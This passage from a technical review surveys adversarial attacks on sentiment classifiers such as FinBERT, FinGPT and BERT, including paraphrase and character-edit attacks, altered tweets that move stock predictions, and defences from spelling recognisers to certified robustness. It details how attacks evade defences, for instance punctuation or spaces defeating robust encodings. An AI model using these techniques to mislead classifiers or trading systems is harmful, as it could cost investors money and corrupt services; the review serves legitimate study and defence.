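Suppose one paraphrase has similarities of 0.95 and 0.90, and another has 0.93 and 0.60. The ratios are 1.06 and 1.55, so the attacker prefers the second. GPT-4o rates it almost as close to the original as the first, but the target represents it very differently from the original. The attacker tries only the three paraphrases with the highest ratios, and GPT-4o checks that each still has the original sentiment.

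The review calls this a black-box attack because it needs no gradients. Leippold and Can Turetken call it white-box, which fits better because computing the ratio requires the target model's internal vectors. These are easy to obtain for FinBERT, since anyone can download the model.

| Model | PhraseBank accuracy before | After | Labels changed, PhraseBank | Labels changed, Twitter financial news | Labels changed, SEntFiN headlines |
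|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% | low forties | low forties |

The falls in accuracy correspond to attack success rates of about 27% for FinBERT and 21% for FinGPT. Both models were trained on PhraseBank, which partly explains their high starting accuracy. Their labels changed far more often on the two collections they weren't trained on.

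For a fund that buys shares on good news and bets against them on bad news, a change from positive to neutral removes a trade, while a change from positive to negative reverses it. When FinGPT's positive labels changed, they mostly became neutral. This happened to 35% of its positive labels on Twitter news and 36% on SEntFiN, while changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT changed labels from positive to negative more often. The review puts these changes at over 20% on PhraseBank but does not make clear whether that is a share of the positive sentences or of all changed labels.

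An earlier thesis on the same attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024), reports a mean absolute error that reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are coded −1, 0 and 1, as is common, a reversal between positive and negative counts twice as much as a move to neutral.

The successful paraphrases show how much both models depend on particular words. FinBERT labels a sentence positive if it says a company "narrowed" its loss, but negative if it says the loss "fell", although a falling loss is good news. The label for a sales forecast changes from neutral to negative when sales are expected to "fall between" two figures instead of to "be" between them.

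The review also says that the models fail when directional words are removed and the reader has to compare the numbers. In its opening example, "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". This doesn't fit the explanation, because the rewrite has two directional words ("increased" and "up") where the original had one ("rose"), and the removal of "10 percent" may have mattered more.

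GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the sentiment, which is weaker than a check by human readers. The risk that a paraphrase altered the sentiment is greatest where the label changed from positive to neutral. PhraseBank treats a bare profit figure as neutral, so a paraphrase that drops the comparison with last year should be labeled neutral. Some of FinGPT's changes to neutral could therefore be correct.

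In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate, 93.4%, for a newer attack called ChameleonAttack. They tested it on models such as FinBERT and collections such as PhraseBank. FinBERT's 27% therefore probably reflects the limited search, with three candidates per sentence, as much as the model itself.

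### When a paraphrase can flip the label

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe these paraphrases mathematically. They measure the same change of wording with two models, a general one that measures how far the meaning has moved and the classifier under attack. A label is at risk when a change that the general model measures as small moves the classifier a long way towards another label.

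Let η be the largest distance that the attacker may move according to the general model. Let γ be the sentence's margin, its distance from the point where the classifier would change its label. Let √Σ be the furthest the classifier can move towards that point for each unit of distance in the general model. The label can flip if

$$\eta \sqrt{\Sigma} > \gamma$$

In this invented example, the attacker can reorder a sentence or change its verb. Either edit moves the general model's vector by 0.1, in directions at right angles to each other. Reordering moves the classifier 0.3 towards the wrong label and changing the verb moves it 0.4, or 3 and 4 per unit of distance. The best mixture of the two moves it √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. If the margin is 1.5, the attacker needs a distance of more than 1.5/5 = 0.3. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity at distance η is 1 − η²/2, so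 this paraphrase would still have a similarity of about 0.955 to the original.

The account's weakness is that its formula assumes that wording can change smoothly and that twice the change has twice the effect. In the example, the best mixture at a distance of 0.3 is 1.8 reorderings and 2.4 verb changes, which no writer can carry out.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the account on 190 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly and on which all the human annotators had agreed. They used Leippold and Can Turetken's attack to generate paraphrases, typically about 35 per sentence, and had usable sets for 185 sentences. They measured the change in meaning with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison.

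At the largest distances, the formula predicted that about 97% of these sentences could flip. The real paraphrases flipped at most about 39%. Four paraphrases per sentence flipped 11%, and 25 flipped 31%. A second version of the calculation, which blends tokens continuously instead of using paraphrases, predicted 76%.

The gap arises partly because a few dozen paraphrases cover very few of the possible directions, and partly because the straight-line formula exaggerates the effect of large changes. It is hard to say how much each contributes. The steady rise from 11% to 39% suggests that more paraphrases would flip more labels, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is safe.

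The account also implies that if FinBERT's internal vector cannot move further than the margin in any direction, no paraphrase within the distance can flip the label, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. This guarantee is too cautious to be useful in practice, because the largest movement in any direction was typically about ten times the largest movement towards another label in the token-blending version, and about five times in the paraphrase version.

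Like TextBugger's similarity limit, a short distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning is unchanged. A general model may place "profit rose" and "profit fell" close together.

### From a wrong label to lost money

Markets can react to a short text within seconds. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions in the White House, and the stock market lost $136 billion in value in a minute. The tweet was not an adversarial example, because it also deceived people.

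Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) recalled that case in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* and asked whether a nearly meaningless edit could also cost investors money. They attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall. These models draw on the mood and news in the tweets, though they don't output a sentiment label.

An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so Xie and colleagues add a new one. It quotes a real tweet about the company with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In their example, the mining company BHP announces a demerger, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". The copy says "exercised in", and the prediction changes from up to down. The attack uses gradients to choose the tweet, the word and the replacement. The table gives the share of correct predictions that it changed, for two versions of the search:

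| Model | Random change | Choices made together | Choices made in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are lower than those for single reviews, partly because the original tweets remain in the input. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original.

Xie and colleagues then simulated an investor who starts with $10,000 and follows Stocknet's predictions for about two years. The portfolio lost 25% of its starting value without the attack and 57% with one altered tweet at a time. The "32% additional loss" is the difference between the two, or $3,200.

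The simulation's assumptions favor the attacker. The attacker has access to the model's gradients, and the investor's software collects the altered tweet in time for the next prediction. The investor never checks a trade or abandons a strategy that keeps losing. The main text doesn't mention trading costs. The result covers one model over one period, so luck could account for part of the difference.

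Hindsight may be a bigger problem, because Xie and colleagues measured their success rates only on predictions that turned out to be correct, and an attacker can't know in advance which ones those will be. They report that the best models are right only about 60% of the time, so an attacker who changed predictions blindly would often turn a wrong one into a right one and save the investor money. If the simulation also attacked only correct predictions, it overstates the loss.

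*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) removes some of these advantages. The attacker has no access to the trading system and alters news headlines on a single day in a test covering 14 months. The system combines a price forecast with sentiment from FinBERT, FinGPT and seven other language models. One attack hides extra text in a headline to change its sentiment. The other puts look-alike characters in the company's name, so that the system fails to match the headline to the right share. The investor could then lose money even if a model labelled the sentiment correctly, because the label would not be linked to the company.

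## Correcting the spelling first, and other defences against character edits

Many of the attacks described so far corrupt a word the classifier relies on, so an obvious defence is to repair the word before classification. Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that restored most of the accuracy BERT had lost to a single chosen edit. A few years later, it failed completely against an attacker who could also insert spaces and punctuation.

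### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

The defence puts a word recogniser in front of an ordinary sentiment classifier to turn each possibly misspelt word into a known one. The defender trains the two separately, so the recogniser can learn from unlabelled text and serve several classifiers.

The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network then processes the sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. The surrounding words can help distinguish whether "fim" means "film" or "firm". Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser to recover the original words from film reviews that they had filled with typos.

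The recogniser knows 10,000 words and answers "unknown" for anything else. They tried three ways of handling an unknown word:

- pass it on unchanged, including any misspelling;
- replace it with "a", a neutral word that is about equally common in positive and negative reviews;
- ask a second recogniser, trained on IMDB reviews, that knows about 78,000 words.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2 with each version and with After the Deadline, a free spelling corrector. The last column gives the share of words that each corrector got wrong when almost every longer word contained a typo.

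| Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | – |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 11.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.6% |

With the neutral word, the success rate of a one-edit attack falls from 49% to 15%. Swapping two inner letters no longer has any effect because the recogniser ignores their order.

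Using the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean reviews by two percentage points. If "soporific" isn't among the 10,000 words, for example, "a soporific film" becomes "a a film" and the criticism disappears. Accuracy fell further on a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It went from 89% to 84% on clean text because the recogniser changed some correctly spelled names.

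### Why the most accurate recogniser wasn't the safest

The second recogniser made the fewest word errors, but the neutral word gave better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different inputs that an attacker can force on the classifier, as a share of the edits tried:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs for } s'_1, \ldots, s'_n}{n}\right]$$

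Here s′₁ to s′ₙ are the edited versions of a sentence s. Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "downbeat", and the recogniser corrects 70 and fails to recognise the other 30. If it passes those 30 on unchanged, BERT can receive 31 different sentences, so the sensitivity is 0.31, and the attacker needs only one that BERT mislabels. If it replaces each of them with "a", BERT can receive only two different sentences, and the sensitivity is 0.02.

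With all four kinds of edit allowed, the sensitivity for models like BERT was 30.3% when unknown words were left unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. The three options rank the same way on accuracy under attack.

Sensitivity is only useful for comparing defences against the same kind of edit. With the neutral word, it is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although swaps do no damage and insertions do the most. A word has only a few possible swaps, so even one output is large relative to their number.

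The difference between 73.0% and 75.0% may be chance. The figures under attack for all four defended versions are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 reviews, where two points would be four reviews. But the neutral word also did better than the second recogniser on the three older classifiers, which makes the explanation more convincing.

### Giving a word and its typos the same code

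A word recogniser predicts the intended word, and an attacker can search for a typo that it will misread. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids this prediction by replacing each word with a code that the word shares with its likely typos. The classifier learns from the codes and never receives the original spelling.

One attack model lets the attacker put one typo in every word, as long as the typo uses only lower-case letters and leaves the word's first and last letters unchanged. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules. An average SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷, compared with about 5 million if the attacker may change only two words.

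They start from the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that share a typo. One method gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of links. "At" and "about" then share a code because both have a typo in common with "abet", although they have none in common with each other. A second method merges groups only while the benefit outweighs the loss of detail. It uses two scores:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)| \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

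ρ is a word's relative frequency and B(w) is the set of codes that the word and its typos can produce. The first score, stability, is best when every word has only one possible code. In the second, fidelity, v is a word's one-hot vector and μ is the average vector of its group, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is best when no words share a code. The method maximises γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab, where γ sets the balance.

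This invented example has a vocabulary of only two words, "bad", with a frequency of 0.75, and "bold", with a frequency of 0.25. A typo can turn either word into "bod", by replacing a letter in "bad" or dropping one from "bold". If the words have separate codes, a shared typo gets the code of the more frequent word, "bad". "Bold" can then produce two codes and "bad" only one.

| Score | Separate codes | One shared code |
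|---|---|---|
| Stability | −1.25 | −1.00 |
| Fidelity | 0 | −0.375 |
| Combined, γ = 0.3 | −0.875 | −0.8125 |
| Combined, γ = 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.6875 |

With γ at 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues chose, a shared code scores higher, so the method merges "bold" and "bad". The code is the group's most frequent word, so the classifier receives "a bold film" as "a bad film" even without an attack. With γ at 0.5, the two words stay separate and the praise is preserved, but an attacker can still turn it into "a bad film" by writing "a bod film". The real vocabulary has many more links, so the actual groups may differ.

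The codes make it possible to check every allowed attack. For 66% of SST-2 reviews, all the misspelt versions produce the same sequence of codes, so a single run of the classifier covers them all. Most of the others have only a few possible sequences. These are the results on SST-2:

| System | No attack | Limited search for an attack | Every allowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | – |
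| Word recogniser and BERT | 89.6% | 53.2% | – |
| Codes from chains of links, and BERT | 80.6% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Codes from balanced groups, and BERT | 83.1% | 82.1% | 80.7% |

The 80.7% is exact for the permitted edits, but the figures for the first two systems are upper bounds that a better search for attacks could lower. Across six language tasks, the balanced codes averaged 71.3% against every allowed attack, and the word recogniser averaged 35.3% against the limited search.

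The loss of detail lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by 10.7 points. If attackers used only the attacks in the table, the codes would produce more correct labels overall only when more than about one review in eight had been altered. A service might still accept the lower accuracy if a label chosen by an attacker does far more harm than an accidental mistake.

### What Charmer did to both defences

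Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer, their search for the fewest character edits, against both defences. They list five limits on the attacker that the earlier tests had assumed:

- no second edit to the same word;
- no change to a word's first character;
- no change to its last character;
- no change to words of fewer than four characters;
- only lower-case English letters, which rules out inserting spaces, digits and punctuation.

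They trained the strongest version of the word recogniser and placed it before a BERT classifier, and trained another BERT classifier on the balanced codes. On clean SST-2 sentences, the two systems scored 88.5% and 83.9%. Then they removed the limits one at a time. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Limits on the attacker | Word recogniser | Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 0.96% |
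| All except the limit on short words | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| All except the limit on repeated edits | 74.1% | 5.46% |
| All except the limit on last characters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except the limit on first characters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except the limit to lower-case letters | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 0.96% to 98.09% comes from allowing other characters while keeping the other four limits. This is probably because Robust Encodings gives the same "unknown word" code to any word that isn't a typo of something on its list. "Cha!rming" gets that code, so one exclamation mark removes "charming" from the review. Adding a space has much the same effect. The word recogniser can't repair "wea k" either, because it predicts one word for each word it receives, so it can't join two together.

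The recogniser was a weak defence even with all five limits on the attack. Charmer flipped 70.3% of the defended classifier's correct labels, with about two edits on average, compared with 96.7% for undefended BERT. Without the limits, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the defended classifier and 1.47 to fool the undefended one, so the recogniser made the attack slightly easier.

These results show that recognising words does not make a classifier safe from character edits in general. But Charmer never broke the guarantee of Robust Encodings within the limits that guarantee was designed for. The exhaustive check implies that at most 2.9% of correct labels can flip under the permitted typos, and Charmer flipped 0.96%. Lifting the limit on short words made no difference, which makes sense because the codes already allowed for typos in words like "was".

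The limits come from research on which misspellings people can still read, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that breaking them may make a word illegible. They argue that this doesn't matter if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. That is plausible for "cha!rming", but without a test on human readers, it isn't clear how many of the successful attacks preserve the sentence's meaning.

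A defender could extend the codes to cover more edits, but more words would then share a code. If first letters can change, the same typo could come from "sad", "mad" or "bad". A polarity classifier might still work with a single code for the three, but an emotion classifier could no longer use them to tell sadness from anger. Deleting symbols inside words would stop "cha!rming" without merging any words, though an attacker could still split words with spaces.

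### Training on attacked text

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. The defender attacks the current classifier, trains it on the examples that fooled it, and repeats the process. The finished classifier needs no separate corrector and runs as fast as before.

In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one chosen edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and adding randomly misspelt reviews to the training data lowered it to 41.0%. The classifiers learned the misspellings they were trained on but didn't generalise to attacks on words absent from the training data.

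Abad Rocamora and colleagues had much more success with a stronger attack and a method called TRADES. For a text x with label y, TRADES minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} D(f(x), f(x'))$$

where L is the ordinary loss, D measures how far the classifier's output moves when an attacker changes x to x′, and β sets the balance between them. The first term rewards correct labels on clean text, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an attack. Finding the worst x′ is the attacker's job. They trained BERT on SST-2 with two different attackers, one-edit Charmer and the word-replacement attack TextGrad, and repeated each experiment with five random starting points.

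| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-edit Charmer | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer's edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad's word changes | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training with Charmer's edits roughly doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack, from 33% to 69%, but lowered accuracy on clean text by about five points. It did not improve accuracy against TextFooler's synonym substitutions.

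Training on word changes seems to have made the classifier slightly more vulnerable to character edits, but the increase may be chance. The 67.3% is an average with a spread of 4.9 points in either direction, and the 64.0% for ordinary training is well within that range. The training clearly didn't help, though, probably because a replacement word still has a familiar vector, while a typo breaks the word into fragments. Learning to treat "terrible" and "dreadful" alike doesn't teach the classifier anything about such fragments.

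The 20.3% figure is also a best case for the defence, because the test used the same attack as the training and allowed only one edit instead of Charmer's usual ten. Even so, Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than spelling correction.

### Detecting an attack

A service could also try to detect tampering instead of correcting the text. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, a method from 2025, hides the words that most influence the classifier and measures how much the classifier's internal representation of the text changes. Hiding a word the attacker has altered should cause an unusually large change, and a small network learns to recognise that pattern.

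A detector like this has to be tested against an attacker who knows about it and keeps only the edits that both flip the label and pass the detector. TextFooler and DeepWordBug aren't designed to avoid detection, so a high detection rate against them is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. The word recogniser also looked much stronger before someone tested it with edits it hadn't been trained to repair.

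False alarms are a problem even without such an attacker. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacks, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the honest reviews. It raises 585 alarms, 495 of them false. A person would have to read all 585 to find the 90 attacks.

### Proof by random deletion

A robustness certificate proves that a text is safe from attacks within a stated number of edits, which a failed attack doesn't prove. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) obtain such a certificate by deleting words at random. They adapted the method from *RS-Del* (2023), which they describe as limited to two labels and tested only on malware.

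The program makes thousands of copies of a review and deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, such as 0.9. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the label for the review. If an attacker changes one word and p is 0.9, that word is missing from about 90% of the copies, and those copies get the same labels as before.

This leads directly to a proof. Suppose the attacker changes r words. With probability pʳ, a copy contains none of them, so the attack can affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. In the worst case, the winning label loses that share and the runner-up gains it. The label is therefore safe as long as

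$$\mu_1 - (1 - p^r) > \mu_2 + (1 - p^r)$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two labels' shares of the votes. Solving for r gives the certified radius, the largest number of edits that the proof covers:

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose 70% of the copies of a review vote positive and 30% negative, with p at 0.9:

| Words changed | Largest share of votes affected | Lowest "positive" share | Highest "negative" share |
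|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The proof covers up to two changed words. With three, the label might still hold, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. The formula gives the same answer, since log₀.₉ 0.8 is about 2.1. Insertions and deletions are no worse than replacements, so the radius covers any mixture of these edits. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six words at this deletion rate.

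The program estimates the shares from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit for μ₁ and a cautious upper limit for μ₂. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies and a 95% confidence level, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on IMDB with a RoBERTa classifier trained on reviews with words deleted. At a deletion rate of 90%, accuracy on clean reviews was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary classifier, and the median certified radius was two words. At a deletion rate of 95%, the median rose to three and accuracy fell to 85.6%. Accuracy fell more on IMDB than on any of the other four collections, which cover news topics, spam and unreliable news. They suggest this is because sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not".

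This certificate counts any change to a word as one edit, whether "terrible" becomes "terrib1e" or "%xq!". A space inside a word, as in "wea k", counts as two edits because it replaces one word and adds another. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the five limits that Charmer exploited. A radius of two words is also useful, since TextBugger changed only about two or three words per IMDB review to fool Amazon's service.

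Its weakness is that it protects the label even when the edit changes the opinion. Changing two words seldom reverses the opinion in a review of 231 words, the average length in the test, but easily reverses it in a one-line review. A deletion rate of 90% would also leave only two words of a twenty-word sentence, and the word that states the opinion would often be missing. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable, which might help with short texts.

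Random deletion also helps against attacks that go beyond the radius. This table gives accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Ordinary RoBERTa | With random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.0% | 49.9% |
| TextFooler | 8.0% | 54.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 9.2% | 55.3% |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each attack had ten minutes per review, and timeouts counted as failed attacks. The defended classifier has to label 100 copies for every query, so an attacker gets fewer queries in that time.

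### Proof by limiting what one edit can do

A second kind of certificate counts characters instead of words. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, present LipsLev, which calculates the most that a single character edit can change a classifier's scores. This maximum is called a Lipschitz constant. If g is the lead of the correct label over another label and G is the most that one edit can reduce it, the certified radius is

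$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

The film review at the start scored 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative, a lead of 3.0. If one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1.2, two edits leave at least 0.6, so the label is safe. A third could bring the lead below zero. With more than two labels, the calculation compares the top label with each of the others, and the smallest remaining lead determines whether the label is safe.

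To find G, LipsLev calculates a limit for each layer of the network and multiplies the limits together. The first limit is the largest change that inserting, deleting or replacing one character can make to the input vectors. If that limit is 1, the next layer can at most double a change, and the final layer multiplies it by at most 0.6, then G is 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

In an ordinary network these products can become so large that the radius is zero for every text. LipsLev therefore keeps G at or below 1 during training. It divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains.

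The resulting proof is certain, unlike one based on random votes, and needs only one run of the classifier. An earlier certificate for characters needed a run for every possible one-character replacement, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for a long text, and it didn't cover insertions or deletions. Jones and colleagues report that the earlier method guaranteed 74.9% accuracy on SST-2 against three replaced characters.

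LipsLev covers more kinds of edit, but its guarantees are weak. On AG's News, a news-topic dataset, it certified correct labels for 38.8% of items against one edit and 13.9% against two. It also gives certificates for one and two edits on SST-2 and IMDB. Attacks may still fail on the texts it can't certify, because multiplying the limits for each layer assumes that one edit does the most damage possible in every layer at once, and a real edit may never do that.

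So far, the method applies only to convolutional networks, which are simpler than BERT and combine neighbouring characters in small windows. BERT's tokeniser makes a similar proof harder because changing one letter can turn a single token into three.
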